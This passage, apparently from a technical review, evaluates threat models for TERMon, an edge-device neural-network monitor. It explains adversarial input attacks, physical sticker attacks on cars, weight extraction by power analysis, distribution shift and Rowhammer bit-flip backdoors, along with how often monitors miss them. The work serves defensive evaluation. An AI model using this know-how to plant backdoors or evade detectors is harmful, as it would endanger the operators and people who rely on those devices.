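An attacker can also make an undamaged model fail by changing its input. An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered on purpose so that the model errs, often too slightly for a person to notice. (An image that triggers a planted backdoor is a different case, because it works only if someone has already tampered with the model.)

Sateesan and Dushku assume this attacker has white-box knowledge, which they define narrowly to exclude knowledge of the monitor. In their threat model, they don't specify where the attacker gains access to the input, how large the change may be or how many attempts the attacker gets. They fix the size of the change in their experiments, but not the point of access or the number of attempts.

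### What white-box knowledge allows

Anyone who has a model's architecture and parameters can run it on their own computer, try as many inputs as they like, and compute gradients. A gradient gives, for each value in the image, how fast the model's error changes as that value increases. Training uses the same kind of calculation to find changes to the weights that reduce the error. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient to find changes to the image that increase the error.

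A threat model should specify the attacker's knowledge and access separately, because white-box knowledge of a model does not include write access to the device running it. Someone who buys a camera and copies its model may know every parameter of an identical camera above a bank's door, but they can only change what appears in front of that camera and can't flip a bit in it or edit its output.

### The attacker's problem

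Let *x* be the image, *y* its correct label, *δ* the attacker's change and *f* the whole network. The loss ℓ is a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. The attacker tries to solve

$$\max_{\delta}\; \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

while keeping every pixel within its valid range. The budget *ε* limits the change to any one value, but the attacker can spend it on all the values at once.

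That freedom is what makes tiny changes effective. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. Suppose a score were simply a weighted sum of these values, with every weight equal to 0.05 or −0.05. Moving each value by 8/255 in the direction that raises the score would change it by

$$3{,}072 \times 0.05 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 4.8$$

Changes of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.09. For small changes, a real network often behaves enough like a weighted sum to show the same effect.

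Sateesan and Dushku use two standard attacks. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) describes both. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient once and moves every input value by the full *ε* in the direction that increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point within the budget and takes several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time and staying within the budget. TERMon's test uses PGD-10, which takes ten steps.

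Both attacks had a budget of 8/255. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software commonly divides by 255 to get a number between 0 and 1. The attacker can therefore change each colour value by at most eight levels, or about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 can fall to 0 or rise to 11.

Changes this small barely affect TERMon's two input features, the mean and standard deviation of the input values. If the increases and decreases balance, the mean stays the same. If the pattern of changes is unrelated to the picture, a standard deviation of 0.25 rises only to

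$$\sqrt{0.25^2 + (8/255)^2} \approx 0.252$$

### Five choices to write down

| Choice | Options | TERMon's test |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the input | The scene in front of the sensor, or the values in the input buffer | Every input value |
| Goal | Any wrong answer, or one particular wrong answer | Any wrong answer |
| Size of change | A limit per value, a limited area, or no limit | Eight levels per colour value |
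| Attempts | On the victim's device, and on the attacker's own copy | No limit stated |
| Knowledge of the model | Inputs and outputs only, related data or models, or the full parameters | Architecture and parameters |

Access matters most for an edge device. An attacker with digital access can set individual values in the image. This is realistic when the image arrives over a cable or network that the attacker controls. An attacker who has to write to the input buffer on the device probably has enough privilege to change the weights or the output too, and wouldn't need eight-level changes to the image. A threat model that grants digital access should include the reason the attacker can't do something simpler.

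An attacker with physical access to the scene can put up a sticker, a poster or a light. They can't control every pixel, and the change has to keep working as the distance, angle and lighting vary. But they can change a pixel by more than eight levels, and a sticker may turn white pixels black. TERMon's test therefore doesn't show how well it would detect stickers. A large patch may or may not disturb its features more than PGD does.

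The attacker's goal affects how hard the attack is. Aldahdooh and colleagues report that forcing one particular wrong answer takes larger changes to the input and succeeds less often than causing any error. The goal could also affect TERMon's detection rate, since the predicted class determines which ranges apply.

A threat model needs separate limits on attempts against the attacker's own copy and attempts against the victim's device, because failures on the copy have almost no consequence and nobody else sees them. An attacker could spend a month refining a sticker at home and use it once on the victim's camera. A limit on queries to the victim's device restrains only an attacker who has neither a copy nor a good substitute.

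The terms for an attacker's knowledge vary between authors. Aldahdooh and colleagues call attackers "gray-box" if they know the training data but not the architecture. These attackers have to train a substitute model and attack that instead. This can work because adversarial inputs often transfer, meaning an image designed to fool one model also fools another. The same authors grade the attacker's knowledge of any detector on a separate scale.

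### Printed patches and commercial cars

A physical attacker who can't access the model relies mainly on transfer. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested how well transfer works on four commercial car models from 2023 and 2024. They tried to hide STOP signs and 25 mph signs from the cars with printed stickers. They did not know how the cars' software worked, so they designed the stickers on two publicly available detectors, using three published methods. With five pairings of car and sign, this gave 30 combinations, and they tested each one in three drives.

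The sticker worked every time in two of the 30 combinations, both involving the STOP sign and the same car, and failed every time in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer success rate of 51.6% in the original papers.

Wang and colleagues think that a major reason may be how the cars remember signs. Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory after it had been out of sight for 60 seconds, until they passed its position. To hide a sign from such a car, the sticker has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. Suppose there are ten such moments, independent of one another, and the sticker works 90% of the time at each. The chance of hiding the sign throughout is

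$$0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$$

A fake sign has to fool the car only once, because the car remembers signs it has registered. If the sign has a 10% chance of fooling the car at each of ten independent moments, the chance that the car registers it is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. The same memory makes real signs harder to hide. When Wang and colleagues took it into account, some hiding attacks that had seemed to succeed 50% to 90% of the time dropped to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

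Memory can't fully explain the road results, though. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its STOP sign recognition, and the car that the stickers fooled had it. The cars' models may differ too much from the public detectors, in which case an attacker who had extracted the real model might do much better. The tests also took place at 5 mph in a sunny rooftop car park, with only three runs per combination.

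Physical attacks can still work on products. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs could consistently fool a commercial car's system in real driving conditions, without access to the model. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) also lists attacks on sign recognition that use projectors, lasers and shadows, and classes them as black-box. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) covers attacks that use light people can't see. A limit on how much each pixel can change doesn't describe any of these attacks well.

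The car tests also show why a threat model should define what counts as a successful attack. If a car remembers signs it has seen, one wrong inference may not be enough to hide a sign, but it could be enough to plant a fake one. A door camera that unlocks on a single frame has no such memory to protect it from either kind of attack.

### Is white-box access realistic?

A threat model that assumes the attacker has full (white-box) knowledge of the AI model also covers every attacker who knows less, because a better-informed attacker can ignore the extra knowledge. If a model withstands white-box attacks of a given size, its maker doesn't have to guess how much information about it has leaked. Full knowledge is also often a plausible assumption at the edge, where customers own the devices and can open them.

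Opening a device does not always reveal the weights. If the chip blocks memory reads, the attacker may turn to power analysis, which infers secret values from the chip's electricity use. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, found this much harder for neural networks than for encryption keys. In simulations without measurement noise, fewer than ten recordings of power use recovered an AES key. A working copy of a simple eight-layer network took 5,000 recordings, and 200,000 were not enough for a ResNet-18. With realistic noise, even the first layer needed more than ten million. They know of no attack that has recovered every layer of a realistic trained model from an edge device.

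This weakens the claim that anyone who owns a device has its exact weights, but an attacker doesn't need exact weights. Qaiss and colleagues found that an approximate copy takes far fewer recordings and can stand in for the original model when designing adversarial inputs. In their noise-free simulations, the effort required rose exponentially with depth, so small edge models with few layers are easier to copy. TERMon's test network has only five. Masking, a standard defence against power analysis, may not be available on these devices. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a survey of AI on microcontrollers that judged it too demanding for such chips, though it found secure boot and hardware locks on memory feasible.

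Many security researchers object that real attackers rarely work like this. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, use real cases to argue that attackers use simple tactics and that practitioners have therefore given low priority to defences against adversarial inputs. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion detectors. An outsider can't see such a model's gradients or send it test queries, so blind changes to the traffic are a more practical attack.

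In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 practitioners what access third parties had to their AI systems. Only 4.1% reported access to both the model and its inputs, which white-box attacks need. The share rose to 34.6% when access to the model was not required. Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries needed by 11 published black-box attacks. Eight needed between 100 and 1,000, but only 4.8% of practitioners set a limit in that range. More often they allowed no queries, fewer than 100 or an unlimited number.

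In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that someone with enough access to alter a medical scan undetected could more easily alter the patient's record. Making a model robust also tends to lower its accuracy on ordinary inputs. If a model is 95% accurate, 1% of its inputs are attacks and every error costs the same, then robustness is worth losing at most 0.95 percentage points of that accuracy, even if it stops every attack and adds nothing to the cost of training.

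The objection is persuasive for a model on a company's own server but much weaker for a model inside a product. Raff and colleagues themselves make an exception for models that end users receive and can reverse-engineer. Their example is an antivirus product sold to the public. Researchers studied their copy and worked out how to get malware past it. Grosse and colleagues asked about access that companies provide, so a company could truthfully report none while selling cameras with readable flash memory. The assumption that all errors are equally harmful also fails for a vehicle, where one error that an attacker causes at a junction may do far more harm than a thousand ordinary ones. Raff and colleagues accept that the harm can differ by orders of magnitude.

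An attacker can also find a harmful input without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one. This search is less efficient, but it needs only the model's outputs, which the owner of a device can usually observe. For an edge device, it is therefore sensible to assume the attacker has white-box knowledge of the model unless there is specific evidence that its weights are hard to extract, and to be much more careful about assuming the attacker has digital access to the input.

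### TERMon's results on altered images

Sateesan and Dushku applied both attacks to 4,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They measured detection only on the images where the attack changed the model's decision. They used the same limits as in the tests with corrupted weights, where TERMon flagged 1.03% of clean inferences.

| Attack | Images fooled | Flagged, ranges per class (TERMon) | Flagged, one range for all classes | Flagged, reference detector |
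|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 3,233 | 1.3% | Not reported | Close to 1% |
| PGD-10 | 3,339 | 16.1% | 4.1% | 2.5% |

The attacks were highly effective. The network classifies 84.0% of clean images correctly, so it would get about 3,360 of these 4,000 right. If all the fooled images came from that group, PGD succeeded on about 99% of the group and FGSM on about 96%.

TERMon flagged only 1.3% of the FGSM images, or about 42. The false-positive rate alone would produce about 33, so the difference could be chance. It did better on PGD, flagging about 540 images, but it missed around 2,800 successful attacks. The alarm rule doesn't help with a single doctored image, because it needs two flags within three inferences.

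Sateesan and Dushku attribute the higher PGD rate to the separate ranges for each class. A successful attack changes the predicted class, so TERMon compares the inference with the wrong class's normal behaviour. If an attack changes the prediction from "frog" to "ship", the picture still has the colours and contrast of a frog, and the network's activations may still resemble those for a frog. These values may fall outside the ranges for ships but inside a single range for all classes, which fits the drop from 16.1% to 4.1%.

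This explanation is probably right but incomplete. FGSM also changed the predicted class of every image in its test, yet the flag rate barely rose. The reference detector also uses the predicted class, measuring how far all eight features together lie from the average for that class, but it flagged only 2.5% of the PGD images. Ranges per class therefore seem to help only when the attack pushes at least one feature far from what is normal for the new class and the monitor tests each feature separately. PGD may push a feature that far by making the model unusually confident in its wrong answer, whereas a single FGSM step may leave its confidence in the usual range. A count of the flags each feature raised would test this, but Sateesan and Dushku don't give one.

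PGD is normally the stronger attack on a model, and here it fooled the model on slightly more images, but TERMon detected it much more easily. The attack that causes the most errors is therefore not necessarily the hardest to detect. The rule that a white-box test also covers weaker attackers applies to model errors, not to a monitor's detection rate. A crude attack by someone who knows nothing about the model could be harder to detect than PGD.

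For the same reason, a high detection rate on one attack is weak evidence about others. In *Runtime Detection of Adversarial Attacks in AI Accelerators Using Performance Counters*, Rahaman, Chatterjee and Bhunia (2025) report about 97% accuracy for SAMURAI, a hardware monitor that tracks low-level activity in the chip. But they trained and tested it only on DeepFool, an attack that searches for a change just large enough to alter the model's answer. They give no false-positive rate. On an even mix of normal and altered images, 97% accuracy is compatible with a false-positive rate anywhere from 0% to 6%, while TERMon's limit is 1%, so the two monitors' headline figures are not comparable.

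Sateesan and Dushku claim no adversarial robustness for TERMon. Most attacks went undetected, detection depended heavily on the attack, and earlier research had repeatedly broken detectors of adversarial inputs once attackers knew how they worked. They included the attacks to test whether the eight features carry enough information to separate altered images from clean ones, and at a false-positive rate of 1% the features mostly do not. Their comparison with other defences marks adversarial inputs as "evaluated" for TERMon but lists its effectiveness as "no claim". This distinction is easy to miss because the threat model lists adversarial inputs among the threats it covers.

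## Including distribution shift that no attacker causes

An input can mislead a model even if nobody has altered it, for example because of fog, a scratched lens or an object the model never learned to recognise. Sateesan and Dushku include such inputs in TERMon's threat model, but as a runtime condition rather than an attack.

### What shifts

Treat each image *x* and its correct label *y* as a random draw. The probability of drawing a particular pair has two factors:

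$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

The first factor describes how often each image turns up, and the second describes which label is correct for it. Distribution shift means that the pairs a device meets in use follow a different distribution from the training data:

$$p_{\text{use}}(x,y) \neq p_{\text{train}}(x,y)$$

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses the term "covariate shift" for a change in *p*(*x*) that leaves *p*(*y*|*x*) the same. For example, a picture of a cat at night should still be labelled "cat", but a model trained on daytime pictures has seen few like it.

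Changed surroundings, such as rain or fog heavier than the designers expected, usually cause a covariate shift. So does a degrading sensor. Hodge and colleagues mention cameras that blur, mountings that wear until the camera vibrates and, in software, a temperature module that works in Celsius inside a system that expects Fahrenheit. Unlike fog, which lifts by itself, a worn mounting normally gets worse until somebody repairs it.

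An input outside the model's task is a different problem, because none of the model's classes is correct. If a camera's model classifies images into ten kinds of object, it will still assign one of those ten to an image of a house number.

Safety engineers also use the term operational design domain for the conditions in which the maker claims the system is safe. Its limits need not match those of the training data. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a sign detector built for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's domain, while a rare European sign is inside it, even though the training set may contain too few examples for the model to learn that sign. The threat model has to cover the rare European sign because the maker has promised that the car will handle it, but could exclude the Chinese sign.

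### Why a security document should cover the weather

Distribution shift causes the same silent failure as an attack, and the same monitor has to detect it. TERMon doesn't identify causes, so it flags errors caused by fog the same way it flags those caused by a corrupted weight. Operators who left fog out of their threat model might respond by reloading the model, which would fix a corrupted weight but wouldn't help the model see through fog.

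The threat model must also define which flags count as false positives. TERMon's false-positive rate of 1.03% covers only clean inferences, so it doesn't measure how often TERMon would flag a healthy model that performs well in snow.

For distribution shift that no attacker causes, such as fog, the specification needs to list conditions, each with a severity, a frequency and a duration, instead of an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Here is an invented example for a camera above a factory gate.

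| Condition | Severity | Frequency | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Visibility down to 50 m | 20 days a year | About 3 hours |
| Dirt on the lens | Up to 30% of the view | Builds up every month | Until someone cleans it |
| Animal at the gate | Not among the model's classes | Twice a week | A few seconds |

Frequency and duration together give the number of inferences *n* that the device makes under condition *k* in a year. Severity determines the model's error rate *e* and the share *d* of those errors that the monitor flags. The expected number of errors that pass without a flag is then

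$$\sum_k n_k\, e_k\, (1 - d_k)$$

At ten images a second, the model would run 2.16 million inferences a year in the fog listed in the table. If it got 40% of them wrong and the monitor flagged 15% of those errors, about 730,000 wrong answers a year would go unflagged.

This sum makes sense only because fog occurs independently of the monitor's weaknesses. For weather and wear, poor detection in a rare condition may be an acceptable risk. An attacker would pick whichever condition gave the best chance of an unflagged error, so someone who dirties the lens on purpose must be listed as an attacker.

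### Harmful and harmless shift

Metres of visibility don't show how much the model suffers. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines harm through the model's expected loss at time *t*:

$$R_t = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_t}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

Here *P*<sub>*t*</sub> is the distribution of inputs and labels at time *t*, and *R*<sub>0</sub> is the loss under the normal conditions in which the model is known to work. A shift is harmful if *R*<sub>*t*</sub> exceeds *R*<sub>0</sub> by more than some tolerance, which somebody has to choose. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the expected loss is the error rate. TERMon's test network has a normal error rate of 16%, so with a tolerance of five percentage points, a shift would count as harmful once the error rate passed 21%.

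Distribution shift can do harm gradually. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened CIFAR-10 test images in steps, and the accuracy of a ResNet-34 fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and finally 37.9%. No obvious brightness marks the point where the images stop being normal. At the first step they already look different, but the model still classifies four out of five correctly.

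The harm from distribution shift also depends on the exact model in the device. *Recti-Q* (2026) reports that rounding weights to four bits barely changed accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures. On sketches, the same rounding lowered one small network's accuracy from 68.6% to 64.6%. This was the largest drop, and the others the paper highlights were between 1 and 1.5 points. A maker who tests the full-precision model but ships the compressed one could therefore underestimate the harm.

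### Should a monitor predict errors instead?

Guérin and colleagues object to monitoring for unfamiliar inputs. They argue that users need a monitor that rejects wrong answers, and that unfamiliarity is only a proxy for error.

To test how well detecting unfamiliar images substitutes for detecting a model's errors, researchers simulated a perfect detector, which flags every unfamiliar image and no ordinary one. They tested it with two network designs and 27 sets of unfamiliar images, including altered pictures and adversarial inputs. With images from outside the model's task, the detector missed more than 7% of the model's errors in at least half of the tests. It did worse on the other kinds of unfamiliar images.

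Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would miss some errors, because models also make mistakes on ordinary images. Suppose TERMon's test network receives 1,000 ordinary images and 1,000 from outside its task. It gets about 160 of the first group wrong and all of the second. The detector would catch 1,000 of the about 1,160 errors, or 86%. It would also reject correct predictions under mild shift. At the first brightness step above, correct predictions would make up four out of five of its flags.

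A device in use has no labels, so it can't measure its own errors. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes measuring performance decay without labels as impossible unless one makes further assumptions. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a monitor that makes such assumptions about the shift. If they hold, it provably both detects harmful shifts and resists flagging harmless ones.

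But this reply leaves part of the objection unanswered. Guérin and colleagues are mainly concerned with how researchers test monitors, and test images do have labels. The choice of test also matters, because in their experiments six monitors ranked differently when scored on the model's errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set monitors' thresholds, adopts their standard and counts a flag as correct only if the model's answer was wrong.

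They are right about testing, but a threat model should still list unfamiliar conditions. A correct answer in dense fog may be luck, and Hodge and colleagues point out that a system's safety case no longer holds once the system leaves its design domain. The threat model should therefore include three measurements for each condition: the model's accuracy, the share of wrong answers that the monitor flags and the share of right answers that it flags.

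Guérin and colleagues also suggest removing misclassified training images before setting a monitor's limits. When they did this for a range-based monitor, the average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. TERMon sets its ranges from all the training images, and so few lie beyond each limit that a handful of misclassified ones could make a range much wider. Removing them might help, though TERMon would then flag more of the hard but normal images.

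### TERMon's results on shifted images

Sateesan and Dushku tested TERMon under distribution shift with two datasets. CIFAR-10-C is a standard set of CIFAR-10 test images with 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers. The table gives the share of images that TERMon flagged, with the corruptions at their highest severity.

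| Images | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Clean CIFAR-10 | 1.03% |
| SVHN | 13.6% |
| Contrast | 76.2% |
| Fog | 15.3% |
| Brightness | 5.7% |
| Impulse noise | 5.1% |
| Snow | 4.1% |
| Each of the other ten corruptions | Below 2.3% |

SVHN contains images of digits, which are not among the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so every answer the network gave was wrong. TERMon missed 86.4% of these errors. The corruption results are harder to judge because Sateesan and Dushku don't give the network's accuracy on the corrupted images. If the network still classified most of the brightened images correctly, the 5.7% flagged would largely be nuisance flags, but if it misclassified most of them, 5.7% would be a very poor detection rate. For corrupted weights, they reported the loss of accuracy next to every flag rate, and doing the same here would have distinguished harmful shift from harmless shift.

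Contrast stands out because it acts directly on one of the eight monitored features. Lowering the contrast moves every pixel value towards the image's mean *m* by some factor *c*:

$$x' = m + c\,(x - m)$$

The mean stays the same and the standard deviation shrinks to *c* times its original value. With *c* = 0.2, a standard deviation of 0.25 falls to 0.05, which few normal pictures would have. Fog also reduces contrast, which probably explains why it ranks second.

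Most other corruptions change several features slightly. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would visibly degrade a picture but raise its overall standard deviation only from 0.25 to about 0.27.

Brightening changes the mean, which is a monitored feature, but ordinary photographs range from dark to bright, so the normal range for the mean has to be wide.

Sateesan and Dushku also tried the input's standard deviation as the only feature. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it detected 82.4% of the images with severely reduced contrast, more than all eight features together. Their reference detector, which combines the features into one distance, detected only 27.6%. The single feature probably did better than all eight because TERMon gives each of the eight only an eighth of the false-positive budget, which widens its limits. Monitoring more features covers more kinds of anomaly but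 makes each check less sensitive.

SVHN's house numbers are hard to detect because the network responds to them much as it does to difficult but clean CIFAR-10 images, with low confidence and high entropy. Limits wide enough to accept nearly all of those CIFAR-10 images also accept most house numbers. When Sateesan and Dushku expanded the reference detector to 232 features, including the average activation of every channel in the convolutional layers, its detection rate on SVHN rose only from 4.9% to 5.4%.

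*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that this weakness is built into detectors based on a classifier's uncertainty. Entropy measures how unsure the model is about which known label to choose, so it can be high for a blurry frog, which belongs to a known class, and low for a house number, which doesn't. The paper also argues that using the classifier's internal features doesn't solve the problem, because the network learned only to tell the known classes apart. TERMon's SVHN results fit this argument, although its contrast results show that a simple measurement of the input can detect some shifts very well.

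TERMon flagged SVHN images about 13 times as often as clean ones, so a lasting distribution shift could show up in the flag rate over many inferences.

### How a high AUROC can hide poor detection

Research on unfamiliar inputs usually reports a figure called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A detector gives each input a score, and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Each possible threshold produces a false-positive rate and a detection rate. Plotting the detection rate against the false-positive rate for all thresholds gives the curve, and AUROC is the area below it. It also equals the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one:

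$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s_{\text{unfamiliar}} > s_{\text{clean}}\big)$$

Ties count as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Sateesan and Dushku calculated this figure for output entropy, one of TERMon's eight features, and got a respectable 0.836 on SVHN. But with the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, entropy detected only 2.8% of the SVHN images.

A simple model shows how both can be true. Suppose that a third of the clean images are hard and have entropies distributed exactly like those of SVHN, while the other two thirds are easy and have lower entropies than any SVHN image. A random SVHN image then always beats an easy image and beats a hard one half the time:

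$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{2}{3}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.83$$

A threshold that flags 1% of all clean images flags only hard ones, which amounts to 3% of the hard images. It also flags 3% of the SVHN images, because they have the same distribution as the hard images. The real distributions are surely less tidy, but the model comes close to both measured figures. The easy images account for most of the AUROC, but they don't matter at a strict threshold, because the hard images determine where it is set.

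False-positive rates between 0% and 1% take up one hundredth of the ROC curve's horizontal axis, so this part of the curve can contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC. Yet it is the only part that matters for a device whose false-positive rate must not exceed 1%.

AUROC can help in choosing a detector. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, compared it with a measure taken at a single threshold. The two measures led to the same choice of detector for eight of nine types of anomaly. But a buyer can't work out from AUROC how many failures the monitor will catch.

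A second common figure, FPR95, is also easy to misread because papers define it in opposite ways. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, the threshold is set to catch at least 95% of anomalies, and FPR95 is the share of clean inputs flagged by mistake. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025), the threshold is set to accept 95% of clean inputs, and FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs wrongly accepted. Under the first definition, an FPR95 of 20% means 95% detection at a false-positive rate of 20%. Under the second, it means 80% detection at a false-positive rate of 5%, which is still five times TERMon's budget.

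### Other detectors on embedded hardware

*SNAP-UQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for microcontrollers that predicts a layer's activations from those of the previous layer and measures the prediction error. A related design by the same group, *TCUQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025), compares the model's features and outputs with those from the last few inputs. *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees* (Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran, 2025) shrinks a separate neural network for a larger board, the Jetson Nano. That network detects unfamiliar rain and backgrounds in a driving simulator.

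| Detector | Hardware | Shift | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TERMon | Reconfigurable chip with a processor | SVHN | 13.6% detected at a 1.03% false-positive rate |
| SNAP-UQ | Microcontroller | SVHN | AUROC 0.94 |
| TCUQ | Microcontroller | SVHN | AUROC 0.93 |
| Rahiminasab and colleagues, half-size network | Jetson Nano | Simulated rain | AUROC about 0.86 |
| Rahiminasab and colleagues, half-size network | Jetson Nano | Simulated background | AUROC about 0.80 |

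SNAP-UQ may well detect more SVHN images than TERMon at a false-positive rate of 1%, but the SVHN rows aren't enough to establish this. The CIFAR-10 network in the SNAP-UQ tests has an accuracy of 83.7%, almost the same as TERMon's, which makes the comparison fairer. However, an AUROC of 0.94 is compatible with detecting anything from none to about 95% of the SVHN images at that false-positive rate. TCUQ's SVHN test also counts only correctly classified images on the clean side. This removes many of the hard images that cause the overlap, so the result is probably better than it would be on all clean images.

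Lamaakal and colleagues also used labelled examples, including shifted inputs, to set the final scores in their microcontroller designs, whereas TERMon's ranges come from clean images alone. A threat model for a detector tuned on shifted inputs should state which shifts were included, because the detector may do worse on others.

In another respect these tests are better than TERMon's, because they measure harm to the model's accuracy. Lamaakal and colleagues fed each detector a stream of inputs and recorded an event whenever accuracy over the last 100 inputs fell more than three standard deviations below normal. On corrupted handwritten digits, SNAP-UQ raised the alarm a median of 24 inputs after the drop, compared with 42 for a simple confidence check. The researchers chose the thresholds to balance missed events against false alarms, not to meet a fixed false-positive rate.

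TCUQ's threshold follows the recent scores on the device, so the device refuses to answer only on inputs that look worst compared with recent ones. If a lens slowly clouds over, the scores and the threshold rise together, and the detector may start accepting clouded images as normal. TERMon's fixed ranges avoid this, but they would keep flagging a harmless permanent change, such as a repainted wall, if it pushed a feature out of range.

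Unlike TERMon, Rahiminasab and colleagues' detector tests for rain and background separately, so it can identify the cause for the operator. It also takes far more computation to run. The full-size version reached an AUROC of 0.97 for rain and 0.88 for background but took 132 milliseconds per image on the board's processor, too slow for a camera that takes ten images a second. The half-size version took 54 milliseconds.

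Results at a strict threshold would make such designs easier to compare. *Topology-Matching Normalizing Flows for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Robot Learning* (2023) took a step toward this by comparing detectors at low false-positive rates, because its inspection robot had to avoid false alarms about everyday outdoor objects.

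## Placing attacks and faults that fit more than one category

TERMon's threat model covers corrupted weights, crafted inputs and distribution shift. It assumes that a corrupted weight stays corrupted, which gives the monitor many chances to detect it, that a crafted input reaches an undamaged model, and that no attacker causes distribution shift. Some attacks and faults break one of these assumptions, and putting them in the closest category can lead to the wrong test or the wrong response.

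### Backdoors planted by flipping bits

A model with a backdoor behaves normally unless the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, in which case it gives an answer the attacker chose. Planting a backdoor used to require access to the training data or process, but Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, planted one by flipping a single bit of a finished FP32 model in memory.

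In the paper's example, the flip raises a weight in the last layer from 0.75 to 1.5. An ordinary image produces an activation of about 0.1 at that weight's input, so the weight's contribution to one class score rises from 0.075 to 0.15, which rarely changes the model's prediction. The trigger raises the activation to 10, so the contribution becomes 15 and the model predicts that class.

The attack needs both the trigger and the flip. On CIFAR-10, the trigger alone sent 14.3% of images to the attacker's class, and the flip alone sent 10.2%, about that class's normal share. Together they sent 99.96%.

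*ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds backdoors around the bits that actually flip in a given memory chip. *BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) extends this to processors whose main cores share memory with a built-in graphics unit, which is common on larger edge boards. In the table, attack success is the proportion of triggered images that the model assigns to the attacker's class.

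| Study | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images | Hardware assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 99.6% on average | Falls by 0.06 points on average | One exact bit flips in DDR3 or DDR4 memory |
| Roy and colleagues | About 90% | Above 83%, from 90–94% | Attacker has mapped the weak cells of the victim's DDR4 memory |
| Wang, Roy and Fei | 88.9% on average | 86.3% on average, from 92.4% | As for Roy and colleagues, and attacker can pause the victim's program; one Intel chip tested |

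All three attackers know the model's weights and run a program on the victim's machine. Their attacks, like other Rowhammer attacks, therefore don't work on a camera that runs only its maker's firmware. Li and colleagues consider the practical risk low.

The one-bit result also depends on flipping the target bit alone, and hammering usually flips other bits nearby. When Roy and colleagues repeated the one-bit attack with two networks on three memory modules, it did well only against a ResNet-20 on the module with the fewest weak cells. On the module with the most weak cells, the same network's accuracy fell to 64.2% and the trigger worked 66.7% of the time. The larger VGG-16 fell to 75.2% accuracy or lower on every module. The comparison may be a little unfair to the one-bit attack, because they used the same hammering and the same kind of trigger for every attack, and an attacker who needs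 one bit might hammer more gently. Still, accuracy losses this large would make the attack hard to hide. *ROBBIN* gives up some clean accuracy to work on all three modules.

The attack's trigger, a patch covering about a tenth of the image, is a strong adversarial input even without the bit flips. When the ResNet-20 was kept off the weak memory pages of one module, the patch still fooled it in 62% of cases with INT8 weights and 49% with FP32 weights, the same rates as on an undamaged model. Much of the attack's success on this network therefore comes from the patch, and the rest comes from the flips.

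### What a monitor can detect before the trigger appears

Sateesan and Dushku treat a corrupted model as harmless if its accuracy on 8,000 clean images barely changes, and they consider it a strength that TERMon rarely flags such models. But a backdoored model whose accuracy fell by only 0.06 percentage points would also count as harmless by this test.

Could TERMon detect the backdoor by watching the flag rate for long enough? Suppose, generously, that every extra error raises a flag, so that the rate rises from 1.03% to 1.09%. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise, at a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of inferences needed is roughly

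$$n \approx \frac{(1.645+0.84)^2 \times 0.0103 \times 0.9897}{0.0006^2} \approx 175{,}000$$

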